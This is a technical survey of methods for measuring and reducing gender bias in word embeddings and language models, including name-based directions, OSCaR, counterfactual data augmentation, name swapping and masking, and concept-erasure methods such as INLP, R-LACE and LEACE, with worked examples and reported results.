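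Some of the names are ambiguous too. Dev and Phillips tried to avoid ambiguous names such as "hope", but their vocabulary is in lower case and the women's list includes "victoria" and "carolina". On Wikipedia, "victoria" must often refer to the Australian state, and "carolina" to North or South Carolina. The word "kelly" is a surname and a first name for both sexes, and "jackson" is a surname and a city.

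Longer, matched lists would help with all of this, but a single direction may still not fit every group. *What's in a Name?* and Swinger and colleagues found that names cluster by gender and ethnicity together, so the difference between men's and women's names may not point the same way in each ethnic group. A direction from the average man's name to the average woman's name would only partly capture stereotypes about a particular combination of gender and ethnicity.

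### A low score without removing gender

Shin, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embeddings with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation*, tested a simpler variant that Dev and Phillips had included as a baseline. It subtracts the same vector $v$ from every word instead of removing each word's own component along the name direction. On Wikipedia vectors, the career–family effect size fell from 1.605 to 0.255. The science–arts effect fell only from 1.260 to 0.843, and the math–arts effect went from 0.494 to −0.519, reversing the bias.

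The fall to 0.255 cannot mean that gender has gone. Subtracting the same vector from every word leaves all the differences between words unchanged:

$$(a - v) - (b - v) = a - b$$

The variant leaves John and Mary as far apart as before, and a linear classifier could separate men's names from women's just as well. Cosines change because they depend on where the origin is, so WEAT scores, which are computed from cosines, can change too. On Zhao and colleagues' 440 questions, which compare differences between words with he–she, the variant chose the definitional pair 80.22% of the time, the same as the untreated vectors.

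Shin and colleagues had 18 participants rate 84 analogies for freedom from gender bias. The average rating rose from 0.447 to 0.610, compared with 0.491 for hard debiasing. Vectors can therefore produce less biased analogies and a lower WEAT score while still containing all their gender information.

Full projection removes some information, but only along one direction, so it has the same limits as neutralising. Methods that remove many directions are designed to address these limits.

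### OSCaR: keeping the gender of names

Projection may also remove gender information that programs need. Dev, Phillips and two colleagues designed *OSCaR* (Orthogonal Subspace Correction and Rectification) to break the link between gender and occupation without removing information about either.

OSCaR finds a gender direction from "he" and "she" and an occupation direction from ten words such as "scientist", "nurse" and "banker". If gender and occupation were unrelated, these directions would be at right angles, so OSCaR keeps the gender direction fixed and rotates the occupation direction until they are. Other words rotate by an amount that depends on where they lie in the plane containing the two directions. For example, if the directions start 80 degrees apart, the occupation direction turns by 10 degrees and a word halfway between them turns by 5. The other 298 of the 300 dimensions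 stay the same.

A test of sentence understanding shows why this might be worthwhile. With ordinary GloVe vectors, a program gave a 97% probability that "a matriarch sold a watch" implies "a woman sold a watch". After projection, the probability was 16%. Across about 47,000 sentence pairs with such valid gender inferences, the average probability of the right answer was 89.5% with untreated vectors, 84.5% with OSCaR and 81.0% with projection. On sentences where gender should make no difference, such as a doctor buying a bagel, that average rose from 32.1% to 40.0% with OSCaR and 38.2% with projection. OSCaR did slightly better than projection on both sets, but most of the stereotyping remained.

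Dev and colleagues took about 700 men's names and 700 women's names and measured how strongly they were associated with words such as "son" and "daughter". They used the WEAT formula but counted a high score as good, because it meant the names had kept their gender associations.

| Treatment | Association of names with gendered words |
|---|---|
| None | 1.874 |
| OSCaR, direction from he–she | 1.543 |
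| Projection, direction from he–she | 1.389 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.822 |
| OSCaR, direction from names | 1.875 |
| Projection, direction from names | 1.701 |

OSCaR preserves more of the gender information in names than hard debiasing, which neutralises nearly all names. Whether that is desirable depends on the application. OSCaR does not ensure that "engineer" is equally close to John and Mary, because it corrects the relation between two broad directions and leaves associations elsewhere unchanged.

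Projection along a direction built from names lowered the WEAT effect size for the association between names and gendered words from 1.874 to 1.701, a smaller drop than projection along he–she produced. The test excluded the names used to build the direction, so the result shows that hundreds of other names remained consistently aligned with words for their own sex. It does not show how much gender information the projection removed, because the effect size can stay high when an association shrinks evenly.

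## Swapping paired names in the training text

Dev and Phillips randomised words such as "he" and "she" in their training text but left first names in place, and the names stayed linked with different occupations. Hall Maudslay and colleagues swapped the names as well. Their method, the Names Intervention, pairs each of 2,500 men's names with one of 2,500 women's names and swaps the two in the text. It extends counterfactual data augmentation, which changes the training text but not the learning procedure.

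### Counterfactual data augmentation

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, proposed adding to the training text a copy in which each listed gendered word is replaced by its partner. "The woman cleaned the kitchen" gains the copy "the man cleaned the kitchen", so "kitchen" appears with "man" as often as with "woman". If the data has labels, such as the correct answers for a coreference program, the copy keeps them. A data set $D$ of texts $x$ with labels $y$ becomes

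$$D \cup \{(c(x), y) : (x,y) \in D\}$$

where $c$ is the swap.

Lu and colleagues picked their 124 word pairs by hand. The list includes he–she, king–queen, stags–hinds and governor–matron, but no first names. *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) still uses much the same pairs, including manager–manageress.

To measure bias, Lu and colleagues gave a coreference program sentences such as "The doctor ran because he was late", then changed "he" to "she" and compared how strongly the program linked each pronoun to the occupation. The average gap was 3.00. Hard debiasing reduced it to 2.03, augmentation to 1.03, and the two together to 0.51, with almost no change in accuracy.

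A second coreference program kept adjusting its word vectors during training. Hard debiasing the vectors beforehand reduced its bias by only 15%, apparently because the program relearned the bias from the text. Augmentation reduced it by 68%.

### What happens when names stay the same

Swapping every listed word turns "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth". To avoid such errors, Lu and colleagues also wrote a grammatical version of the swap, which skips any gendered word that refers to the same person as a proper noun.

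Hall Maudslay and colleagues objected that leaving a pronoun unswapped when it refers to a named person can strengthen a stereotype. In their example, "Tom ... He is a successful and powerful executive", "he" refers to Tom, so the copy is identical to the original. The training text then links "he" with "executive" twice instead of once.

Whether the stereotype grows relative to the rest of the text depends on who is named. Suppose twelve sentences mention an executive. Ten use "he", and six of those name the man. The other two use "she" and give no name.

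| Training text | Sentences with "he" | Sentences with "she" | Share with "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| With a copy that skips named people | 18 | 6 | 75% |
| With a copy that swaps everyone | 12 | 12 | 50% |

Here the number of sentences with "he" nearly doubles, but their share falls. If all ten men had names and the two women still had none, the copy would add twelve sentences with "he", ten about the men and two in which the women had been changed to men. The share with "he" would then rise to 22 out of 24, or 92%.

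Measurements by Lu and colleagues fit this account. They trained a small language model and compared how likely it was to continue "He is a" and "She is a" with each occupation. Swapping every listed word reduced the average gap by 85%, but the version that skips named people reduced it by only 46%. The comparison somewhat favours the full swap, because the test swaps "he" and "she" in the same way.

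Hall Maudslay and colleagues found a similar difference in word embeddings trained on news. The effect size on the math–arts WEAT, which represents gender by words such as "he" and "sister", fell from 1.32 before treatment to 0.67 with the full swap and 1.16 with the grammatical version.

The full swap turns the example into "Tom ... She is a successful and powerful executive", which balances the pronouns but leaves Tom an executive in both copies.

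### Substitution instead of duplication

Duplicating the text also gives it unusual statistics. Almost every word occurs an even number of times, no word occurs exactly once, and the vocabulary is small for the length of the text. Hall Maudslay and colleagues assumed it was safer to avoid this, since embedding programs are designed for natural text. Their alternative, counterfactual data substitution, replaces each document by its swapped version with probability 0.5, instead of adding a copy.

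The program makes the swaps throughout a document or not at all, which keeps pronouns and names consistent from one sentence to the next. Substitution also leaves the text at its original length, while augmentation doubles it, so training takes about half as long. Adding a second kind of swap, for race or age, would not lengthen the text either.

Substitution avoids duplicating the stereotype, but it does not solve the problem with Tom by itself. If the program skips named people, the twelve sentences above would on average end up as nine with "he" and three with "she", the same 75% as with augmentation.

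The evidence that substitution gives better embeddings is modest. Substitution had the better WEAT score in 80% of comparisons, but many of the differences were not significant. That figure excludes the career–family test on Wikipedia, where the two approaches were indistinguishable. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, point out that no one had demonstrated the supposed harm from duplicated text.

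### Finding a partner for each name

The Names Intervention swaps a name such as Tom along with "he", so the sentence stays grammatical and the program no longer has to identify which words refer to whom. The difficulty is choosing which name should replace Tom.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues took the 2,500 most frequent names of each sex from the US Social Security data. They plotted each name by how many people of its majority sex have it and how many people of the other sex do. More frequent names lie further from the origin, and names shared more evenly between the sexes lie further from the axis for their majority sex. Two names close together on the chart are therefore similar in both frequency and gender-specificity.

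A small example with invented counts shows why both matter.

| Name | Majority sex | Other sex | Total | Gender-specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 990 | 0 | 990 | 100% |
| Jordan | 600 | 300 | 900 | 67% |
| Cyril | 19 | 1 | 20 | 95% |
| Mary | 855 | 45 | 900 | 95% |
| Taylor | 660 | 330 | 990 | 67% |
| Sybil | 20 | 0 | 20 | 100% |

Matching names by total frequency alone pairs John with Taylor, Jordan with Mary, and Cyril with Sybil, and the names in each pair are equally frequent. But a third of the Taylors in this example are men, and renaming one of them John leaves him male. If the program also changes his pronouns, the text will refer to John as "she".

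Matching names by gender-specificity alone pairs John with Sybil, Cyril with Mary, and Jordan with Taylor, with no difference in gender-specificity within each pair. Swapping then turns half of the documents about John into documents about Sybil. Because Sybil hardly appeared in the original text, nearly all of its contexts now come from documents about John, and the embedding represents it as a masculine name.

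Matching by distance on the chart avoids both problems. The distance between John and Mary is

$$\sqrt{(990-855)^2 + (0-45)^2} \approx 142$$

Jordan and Taylor are 67 apart, and Cyril and Sybil are 1 apart, for a total of about 211. Pairing by frequency gives a total of 829, and pairing by gender-specificity gives 1,874. None of the other three possible pairings comes close to 211.

All six pairings of three names on each side are easy to check, but 2,500 names on each side have far too many. Hall Maudslay and colleagues therefore used the Hungarian method, a standard algorithm from 1955 that finds the pairing with the smallest total distance without trying every one. Each name then keeps the same partner throughout the text.

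For names that are also ordinary words, such as Rose, the program uses named entity recognition, which labels the words in a text that name people, places or organisations. It swaps "Rose" only where the label marks a person, which should leave the flower unchanged if the labels are right. Tokpo and Calders found that the method changed "he" to "she" in "When he was just a kid, Mark had a strong passion" but kept the name Mark. They attributed the error to a gap in the list of names. But Mark is common enough that a list of 2,500 men's names would probably include it, so its other meaning as an ordinary word may have contributed.

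### Results on news and Wikipedia

Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained word2vec embeddings on two bodies of text, the Gigaword news collection and Wikipedia. They compared the untreated embeddings with three versions of augmentation, two of substitution and three of hard debiasing. One version of hard debiasing removed a single gender direction, another removed two, and the third removed two and added the 2,500 name pairs to the equalise list.

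The career–family WEAT, which represents gender by sixteen first names, gave these effect sizes:

| Treatment | News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.74 | 1.88 |
| Augmentation with the 124 pairs | 1.79 | 1.87 |
| Substitution, skipping named people | 1.78 | 1.87 |
| Hard debiasing, two directions | 1.15 | 1.67 |
| Hard debiasing with 2,500 name pairs | 0.59 | 0.85 |

Swapping only the 124 pairs had no effect on the names, as one would expect if "John" still appears in its old contexts. Substitution with the Names Intervention lowered the effect size on news to 1.45, which is still large, and the association also remained highly significant on Wikipedia. Hard debiasing did better on this test, even without the extra names.

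On the two arts tests, which use gendered words, adding name swaps to augmentation with the 124 pairs helped considerably for news text. The math–arts effect size fell from 0.67 to −0.49, no longer a significant bias towards men, and the science–arts effect size fell from 1.05 to 0.34. The changes were smaller for Wikipedia text, from 1.58 to 1.06 for math–arts and from 1.66 to 1.54 for science–arts.

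The clustering results were very different. Hall Maudslay and colleagues repeated Gonen and Goldberg's clustering of the 1,000 most gendered words, after reducing the vectors to two dimensions. They used V-measure to score how well the clusters matched the words' original gender leanings, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 meaning no relation.

Substitution with the Names Intervention reduced this cluster purity by 58% on news, to 0.420, and by 39% on Wikipedia, to 0.609. No method without name swapping reduced it nearly as much. These percentages overstate the change, because V-measure falls steeply with the first few errors. If the two groups are equal in size and the errors are evenly divided between them, a score of 0.420 means that about 86% of the words are still grouped with others of the same original leaning. A score of 0.609 means about 92% are.

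A classifier trained as in Gonen and Goldberg's experiment also recovered most of the words' original gender leanings. Its accuracy was lowest after substitution with the Names Intervention, but still 88.9% on Wikipedia.

The swaps did little damage to the rest of the embedding. On the SimLex-999 test of word similarity, the correlation with human judgements fell from 0.385 to 0.380 on news and from 0.368 to 0.362 on Wikipedia. Hard debiasing more than doubled the error rate on analogies that should survive debiasing, such as boy–girl and nephew–niece. All the augmented and substituted versions made fewer errors on these analogies than the untreated embeddings, although some of the improvements on Wikipedia were not significant. Swapping may help because it removes stereotyped associations that led to wrong answers.

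### Passing the name test while the clusters remain

The two measures rank the methods in opposite orders. Hard debiasing with the added names had the lowest scores on the name test, and on news the remaining association was no longer significant (p = 0.15). But it reduced cluster purity by only 11% on news and 1% on Wikipedia. Substitution with the same names left much more association on the name test but reduced cluster purity much more.

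Equalising moves the names after the embedding is trained, but "nurse" stays close to "receptionist" because both words appeared near the same names in the training text. Swapping changes the text before training so that both words appear near a more even mix of men's and women's names, which removes one reason for them to be close together.

An embedding can therefore pass a test built on names and still contain most of its gender information. Both methods in this comparison used the same names, so Hall Maudslay and colleagues also used it to rule out the simplest explanation for their method's success, that it had a longer list.

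The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated. Hall Maudslay and colleagues converted their text to lower case and do not describe removing first names from the 1,000 most gendered words. If many of those words are names, equalising would keep them apart because it leaves each pair with opposite gender components, while swapping would mix them directly. The cluster test would then partly measure the effect on the names themselves instead of the effect on words like "nurse". Gonen and Goldberg's version, which left out nearly all names, would have been a cleaner comparison.

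### Why swapped names keep some of their gender

Swapping names had surprisingly little effect on the test that uses names, possibly because the method matches names by how many people are registered with them, not by how often they appear in the text. Five of the eight men's names in the test are short forms, such as Bill. Many men known as Bill are registered as William, so the method would pair Bill with a woman's name that is much rarer in the news.

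Suppose the name Bill appears 1,000 times and the name paired with it appears 100 times. After substitution, each name appears about 550 times, and about 500 of those contexts originally contained Bill, so about 91% of each name's contexts are now masculine. This is the John–Sybil problem again, and the registrations used for matching don't reveal it. Hall Maudslay and colleagues suggest learning the links between nicknames and formal names from the text, which would help.

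The list has other limits:

- It covers US names. Tokpo and Calders give an example in which a woman called Memory becomes "his" but remains Memory.
- It needs equal numbers of men's and women's names. Hall Maudslay and colleagues suggest letting one name have several partners or choosing partners at random.
- Like other lists of pairs, it leaves out non-binary people and ignores race and age. Hall Maudslay and colleagues thought that name swapping could also reduce racial bias, but expected suitable pairs to be hard to find.

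Unpaired words such as "uterus" and "breastfeed" stay as they are, because a swap has nothing to replace them with.

The ordinary word pairs also cause errors. When Tokpo and Calders ran the method on online biographies, it changed "Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" to "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". It changed the name of a Laura who had been "teaching herself" to program to Anthony, but left "herself" unchanged because the list lacked the pair himself–herself. In another biography, it changed the title of a children's book from *King Bob's New Clothes* to *Queen Lula's New Clothes*.

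### Masking names

Another option is to replace names with a placeholder, so that no word can pick up gender from them. Yarrabelly and colleagues tried this on a small body of text, masking the most common men's and women's names from the Social Security data. They sorted the vectors of 91 stereotyped professions into two clusters and measured how accurately the clusters matched the stereotypes, with 50% meaning no match.

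| Training | Clustering accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 58.0% |
| Each pair of gendered words merged into one | 59.7% |
| Names masked | 58.4% |
| Explicit gender labels | 57.4% |
| Names masked, with explicit gender labels | 51.6% |

Explicit gender labels add a task to training. The program has to predict from each word's vector whether a list labels the word male, female or neutral. This encourages it to store gender in the vectors of listed words and keep it out of the others.

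Masking alone made no difference. Its result was 1.3 points lower than that for merging, but this gap is too small to support what Yarrabelly and colleagues took it to hint at, that names carry more bias than gendered words. The masking result varied by about 3.6 points from run to run. Combining masking with labels gives better evidence, because it brought the accuracy close to chance and labels alone did not. But accuracy was barely better than chance even without any treatment, so this small embedding had little clustering to remove.

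Masking also leaves names without vectors, which makes the embedding less useful for any text that mentions people. Tokpo and Calders also object that names are not masked in the text a system processes once it is in use, so associations between names and gender can return.

Some recent work masks names for other reasons. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models pretrained on text without named entities so that they don't memorise facts about particular people and places. The training text keeps "he" and "she" because they are a basic part of the language, and the paper acknowledges that the models may learn gender bias from them. Names can also be masked while a system is in use, as *What is in a name?* (2025) proposes for programs that turn whole texts into vectors.

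### Counterfactuals written by a model

A language model can rewrite a sentence without a paired counterpart for every word. For *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) collected 98,583 passages that people had rewritten to change someone's gender, race or age, and trained a model to do the same. When told to change "her" to a man in a passage about Queen Victoria, the model produced a passage about King Victor, "an unmarried young man", and changed the pronouns to match.

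Qian and colleagues treated first names as words to change, although they recognised that a name is only a proxy for gender or race. They left words such as "surgeon" alone because they wanted to break the link between such words and gender. Their model can also rewrite a passage to be about someone non-binary or of unspecified gender, which a list of male–female pairs cannot do. They found that language models pretrained on the rewritten text were typically fairer and performed as well as before. They still used a list of 785 terms, including names, along with named entity recognition, to find the passages to rewrite.

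Tokpo and Calders trained their model on the output of the Names Intervention, after other language models had replaced words that looked out of place. Their experiments are also a rare test of what swapping names adds in an application. They trained classifiers to sort biographies into male-dominated and female-dominated jobs, and online comments into toxic and non-toxic. The table gives the difference between men and women in the share of positive cases that the classifier correctly identified.

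| Training text | Biographies | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.105 | 0.940 |
| Word pairs swapped | 0.065 | 0.047 |
| Word pairs and names swapped | 0.045 | 0.021 |
| Rewritten by the trained model | 0.043 | 0.039 |

Adding names to the list reduced the gap by about a third for biographies and by more than half for comments. The trained model was slightly better than the list on one dataset and worse on the other. Tokpo and Calders had deliberately made the data more biased, so the gaps would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

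The rewriting model fixed many of the list's errors, for example by changing Mark to Helen, but it also introduced some of its own. It changed one nurse's bachelor's degree to a master's, and a commenter's "I couldn't read an article" to "I didn't even read an article". Tokpo and Calders did not have outside evaluators check how common such changes were.

### Augmentation in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on language models has mostly tried to make the altered text more natural, and not all of it includes names. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, still start by swapping words from a list. They then use a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to rephrase each sentence with more context, and discard the 30% of results for which the smaller model being trained has the highest uncertainty.

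The new method's main benefit over ordinary augmentation was that it preserved more of BERT's language ability. On StereoSet, a test of stereotyped sentence completions on which an unbiased model would score 50%, BERT ranked the stereotype higher 59.95% of the time before treatment, 58.55% after ordinary augmentation and 57.75% after the new method. It ranked meaningful completions above meaningless ones 79.87% of the time before treatment, 68.41% after ordinary augmentation and 78.67% after the new method.

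*Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) uses names, but only 29 common ones for each sex. Few sentences in its source text contained both an occupation and one of these names, so the researchers repeated each sentence that did with all 29 pairs. This ties an occupation to many names instead of a single pair, but it also produces many near-identical sentences.

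In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) have a rule excluding names from their word lists, because names such as Jordan are ambiguous. GPT-4.1 proposed gendered words and a person checked them, leaving 142 pairs. The reviewer removed the pair "manager" and "manageress" because "manager" is ambiguous and "manageress" is archaic.

They also measured how often swapping goes wrong in ordinary text. One person judged 100 sentences from each method and found that plain swapping made the right decision in only 40% of them. A more careful version skips sentences about politics or history and uses a language model to choose most of the replacement words and check the result. It was right in 77% of its sentences, including those it correctly left unchanged.

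Görge and colleagues then fine-tuned three language models on the altered text and compared the results with fine-tuning on similar unaltered text. Much of the apparent improvement came from the fine-tuning itself. On a test called RedditBias, where 0 is ideal, Llama 3.1 8B scored −4.75 before fine-tuning, −1.16 after training on unaltered text and −1.55 after training on the carefully swapped text. Many earlier studies, including that of Parihar and colleagues, lack this comparison, so some of the gains they attribute to swapping may have another cause.

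The swaps changed how the model completed sentences about occupations. For stereotypically male jobs, training on swapped text instead of unaltered text lowered gender imbalance from 0.30 to 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 0.5. For stereotypically female jobs, the imbalance was already in the female direction and rose from 0.10 to 0.24. The method replaced male words with female ones but not the reverse, so it did nothing to counter the stereotype about female jobs.

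Görge and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on a small amount of text cannot undo what a model learned in pretraining. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports an experiment that instead swapped pronouns in pretraining documents that mention stereotyped professions. The swaps narrowed the accuracy gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences in models of two sizes, for both male and female stereotypes. The model with 1 billion parameters started with more bias and improved more. Because the experiment swapped pronouns, it does not show how much a model would still learn about gender from the first names in the same documents.

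## Learning what to remove instead of listing it

Swapping names requires pairing each name with another and training a new embedding. Concept erasure works on vectors that are already trained and doesn't require pairs. It changes the vectors so that a chosen class of classifiers can no longer predict an attribute, such as gender, from them.

Concept erasure still uses word lists, but only to label some words as male and others as female. A program learns from these examples what to remove, whereas in hard debiasing the listed pairs determine the direction that the method removes. The program then changes every vector in the same way, so "Sybil" can lose gender information without being on any list.

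The protection this gives depends on the class of classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each entry of a vector by a weight and compares the sum with a cut-off. A non-linear classifier, such as a neural network, can also use combinations of entries, and often detects gender when a linear one cannot.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel and colleagues proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in 2020. It removes one learned direction after another:

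1. Label a set of words as male or female.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels from the vectors.
3. Remove from every vector its component along the direction that the classifier used. This projects the vectors onto the classifier's nullspace, where its weighted total is always zero.
4. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing.

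If the classifier's weights form a vector $w$ of length 1, each round computes

$$x' = x - (w \cdot x)\,w$$

This is neutralising without the rescaling, along a direction that comes from the data.

In an invented example, an embedding has two dimensions and four labelled words. The linear classifier that separates the male words from the female ones by the widest margin has weights (0.8, 0.6).

| Word | Label | Before | $w \cdot x$ | After |
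|---|---|---|---|---|
| surgeon | male | (1, 7) | 5 | (−3, 4) |
| boxer | male | (7, −1) | 5 | (3, −4) |
| nurse | female | (−7, 1) | −5 | (−3, 4) |
| cheerleader | female | (−1, −7) | −5 | (3, −4) |

After one round, "surgeon" and "nurse" have the same vector, and so do "boxer" and "cheerleader". The only difference left is between medicine and sport.

Real vectors are less tidy than these. If "cheerleader" starts at (2, −11) instead, the first classifier is the same, but removing its direction moves "cheerleader" to (6, −8), beyond "boxer". A second classifier can then separate those two words and label three of the four correctly. This example has only two dimensions, so removing the second classifier's direction as well would reduce every vector to zero, but an embedding with 300 dimensions allows many more rounds.

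### Results on word vectors

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe vectors for 150,000 common words. They trained the classifiers to tell apart three groups of 7,500 words: those furthest towards "he" on the he–she line, those furthest towards "she", and a group from near the middle.

Before debiasing, a linear classifier separated male-leaning from female-leaning words perfectly. Afterwards its accuracy was 49.3%, no better than guessing. Clusters of the most gendered words matched the words' original leanings exactly before debiasing, but had almost no relation to them afterwards (a V-measure of 0.0031).

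The improvement comes partly from which directions INLP removes, not just how many. Ten rounds of INLP cut the linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after removing the differences between the ten definitional pairs. The comparison may favour INLP somewhat, since a classifier for three groups can use more than one direction per round. But the gap is large, which suggests that much of the gender information lies in directions people would not think to list.

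The three WEAT tests that use first names also lost significance, with p-values of 0.855 for career–family, 0.302 for math–arts and 0.761 for science–arts. Hard debiasing had left all three associations significant, though on a different embedding.

INLP did less well on two other tests. A small neural network still recovered gender from the treated vectors with 85.0% accuracy. The correlation between a profession's original lean and the original lean of its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Part of the remaining correlation reflects ordinary meaning. However, hard debiasing had reduced the same kind of correlation slightly more on the news vectors, so INLP has no clear advantage on this measure.

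The vectors matched human judgements of word similarity better after projection. On SimLex-999 the correlation rose from 0.373 to 0.489, and results on three other tests also improved. Ravfogel and colleagues found this surprising, because projection can only remove information. They suggested, but did not test, that many words have a large gender component unrelated to how similar people judge the words to be.

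### What happened to individual names

The nearest neighbours of first names changed much more than those of ordinary words.

| Name | Neighbours before | Neighbours after |
|---|---|---|
| emma | emily, lucy, sarah | grint, frain, watson |
| sophia | anna, lydia, julia | hagia, antipolis, topkapi |
| john | james, william, paul | deere, scatman, betjeman |
| robert | richard, william, james | pattinson, mccammon, blacksportsonline |
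| abigail | hannah, lydia, eliza | hannah, phebe, josiah |
| william | henry, edward, james | edward, henry, sir |

Many names moved away from other names of the same sex and towards words that occur beside them. "Emma" moved towards "Watson", "Sophia" towards "Hagia" and "John" towards "Deere". The male name "Josiah" became a neighbour of "Abigail", but "Edward" and "Henry" were still neighbours of "William".

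This looks like a loss of more than gender information. "Robert" and "Richard" are both men's names, so removing only the difference between male and female should not move them apart. The neutral group in the training data may explain this. Many strongly gendered words are first names, and most neutral words presumably are not, so a classifier that separates the groups may partly learn to recognise first names. INLP would then remove some of the information that distinguishes first names from other words.

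### R-LACE: one direction at a time is not the best order

INLP removes whatever direction the latest classifier happened to use, which may not be the most useful one to remove. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set up a contest instead. One player chooses a projection $P$ that removes a fixed number of directions, and the other chooses the weights $\theta$ of a linear classifier:

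$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{P}\; \sum_{n} \ell\left(y_n,\; \theta^{\top} P x_n\right)$$

Here $y_n$ is the gender label of word $n$, and $\ell$ measures the classifier's error. The classifier is chosen to minimize this error and the projection to maximize it. An exact solution is hard to compute for classification, so R-LACE searches a larger and smoother set of transformations, then converts the result back to a projection. It aims to defeat every linear classifier at once, but there is no proof that it always succeeds.

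On the GloVe vectors and labels from 2020, removing a single direction reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to almost 50%, a level INLP had not reached after removing 20. This changes how to interpret the earlier finding that gender spans dozens or hundreds of directions. Many directions predict gender, but removing the right one is enough to stop linear classifiers from using any of them.

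In the same paper's three WEAT tests with names, R-LACE reduced the effect sizes from 1.57–1.69 to 0.77–0.80, with p-values of 0.06 to 0.07 afterward. The association between names and stereotyped topics was about half as strong, and the loss of significance does not mean that it had disappeared. Non-linear classifiers still predicted gender with more than 90% accuracy.

### Kernelised erasure

Word vectors can encode gender even when no linear classifier can separate male words from female words. For example, suppose two male words are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two female words are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the groups, but multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for both male words and −1 for both female words.

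A kernel lets a linear method work as if products of a word vector's entries were extra entries. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* runs the R-LACE contest in this larger space, then trains a neural network to map the result back to ordinary word vectors. The researchers hoped that some kernel would capture all the gender information.

None of the kernels tried hid gender from every classifier. When the classifier used the same kernel and settings as the erasure, its average accuracy fell from above 99% to between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel. Changing the settings was enough to undo the protection. With the polynomial kernel, a common type, accuracy returned to 98%. A small neural network recovered gender with 97% accuracy whichever kernel the erasure had used.

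This difference between linear and non-linear protection did not appear in the name tests, where the science–arts effect size fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 with every kernel, including the linear one.

### LEACE and the proof about averages

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear erasure removes all the gender information a linear classifier could use if and only if it makes the average male vector equal the average female vector.

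One half of the proof relies on the convexity of the error measures used to train classifiers. Because of it, a linear classifier's average error on a group is at least as large as its error on the group's average vector. If both groups have the same average vector, no linear classifier can do better than giving the same answer for every word.

The theorem explains why R-LACE needed to remove only one direction. With two groups, there is only one difference between averages. Dev and Phillips's name direction is also a difference between averages, but it comes from twenty names instead of thousands of labelled words.

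Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu)$$

The formula subtracts the overall average $\mu$, rescales with $W$ so that the vectors vary equally in every direction, and uses $P$ to pick out the part that correlates with gender. It then reverses the rescaling with $W^{+}$ and subtracts the result from the original vector. This takes one calculation instead of repeated training.

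The guarantee has limits even against linear methods. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still separate people by gender when both groups have the same average. Suppose a linear score gives three men −1, −1 and 2, and three women 0 each. Both groups average 0, but a cut-off at −0.5 sorts five of the six people correctly. The score therefore still contains gender information, although ordinary training would not find this cut-off because it minimises a convex error.

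The guarantee also applies to the whole dataset, not to each part of it. Women could score higher than men among nurses and lower among surgeons, and the two differences could cancel out. Someone who knew a person's profession could then still use the score to guess the person's gender.

### Effects on classifying biographies

All of these methods also work on vectors for whole texts. Several teams have tested them on nearly 400,000 online biographies, collected by De-Arteaga and colleagues, by having a classifier predict each person's profession from 28 options. The usual measure of bias is the gap between the shares of women and men whose profession the classifier gets right, combined over all professions. The table gives results for BERT vectors, with no additional training of BERT itself.

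| Method | Profession accuracy | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, 300 rounds (2020) | 80.9%, then 75.2% | 0.184, then 0.095 |
| INLP, 100 directions (2022) | 79.1%, then 71.9% | 0.145, then 0.099 |
| R-LACE, one direction | 79.1%, then 78.9% | 0.145, then 0.109 |
| LEACE | 79.3%, then 77.3% | 0.198, then 0.084 |
| LEACE, profession classifier refitted | 79.3%, then 78.1% | 0.198, then 0.158 |

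LEACE seems to do best until the profession classifier is refitted to the treated vectors, which brings much of the gap back. The INLP and R-LACE results already include this refitting, so the last row is the fairer comparison. INLP reduces the gap more than the other two but also lowers accuracy more.

In 2020 Ravfogel and colleagues also trained each INLP classifier on one randomly chosen profession. They did this to remove gender differences within professions as well as across the whole dataset, and it may explain part of the larger reduction.

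Removing gender information does not reliably reduce bias. Ravfogel and colleagues trained BERT to predict professions and then applied R-LACE. R-LACE cut the accuracy of linear gender prediction from 96.9% to 54.6%, but the gap between women and men fell only from 0.123 to 0.117.

### Removing gender from non-linear classifiers too

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) compares linear and non-linear methods on about 22,000 GloVe vectors. The paper's own method, LEOPARD, searches for a projection that gives male and female vectors the same distribution, not just the same average. Two earlier methods, FaRM and KRaM, train a neural network to spread out the vectors within each gender group until the groups are hard to tell apart.

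The table shows how often a neural network then predicted a word's gender correctly (chance is 50%) and how well the vectors matched human judgements of word similarity.

| Method | Gender recovered | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.70 |
| LEACE | 96.3% | 0.69 |
| FaRM | 52.7% | 0.57 |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 0.58 |
| LEOPARD, keeping 75 of 300 dimensions | 57.3% | 0.45 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD, keeping 125 dimensions | 51.8% | 0.64 |

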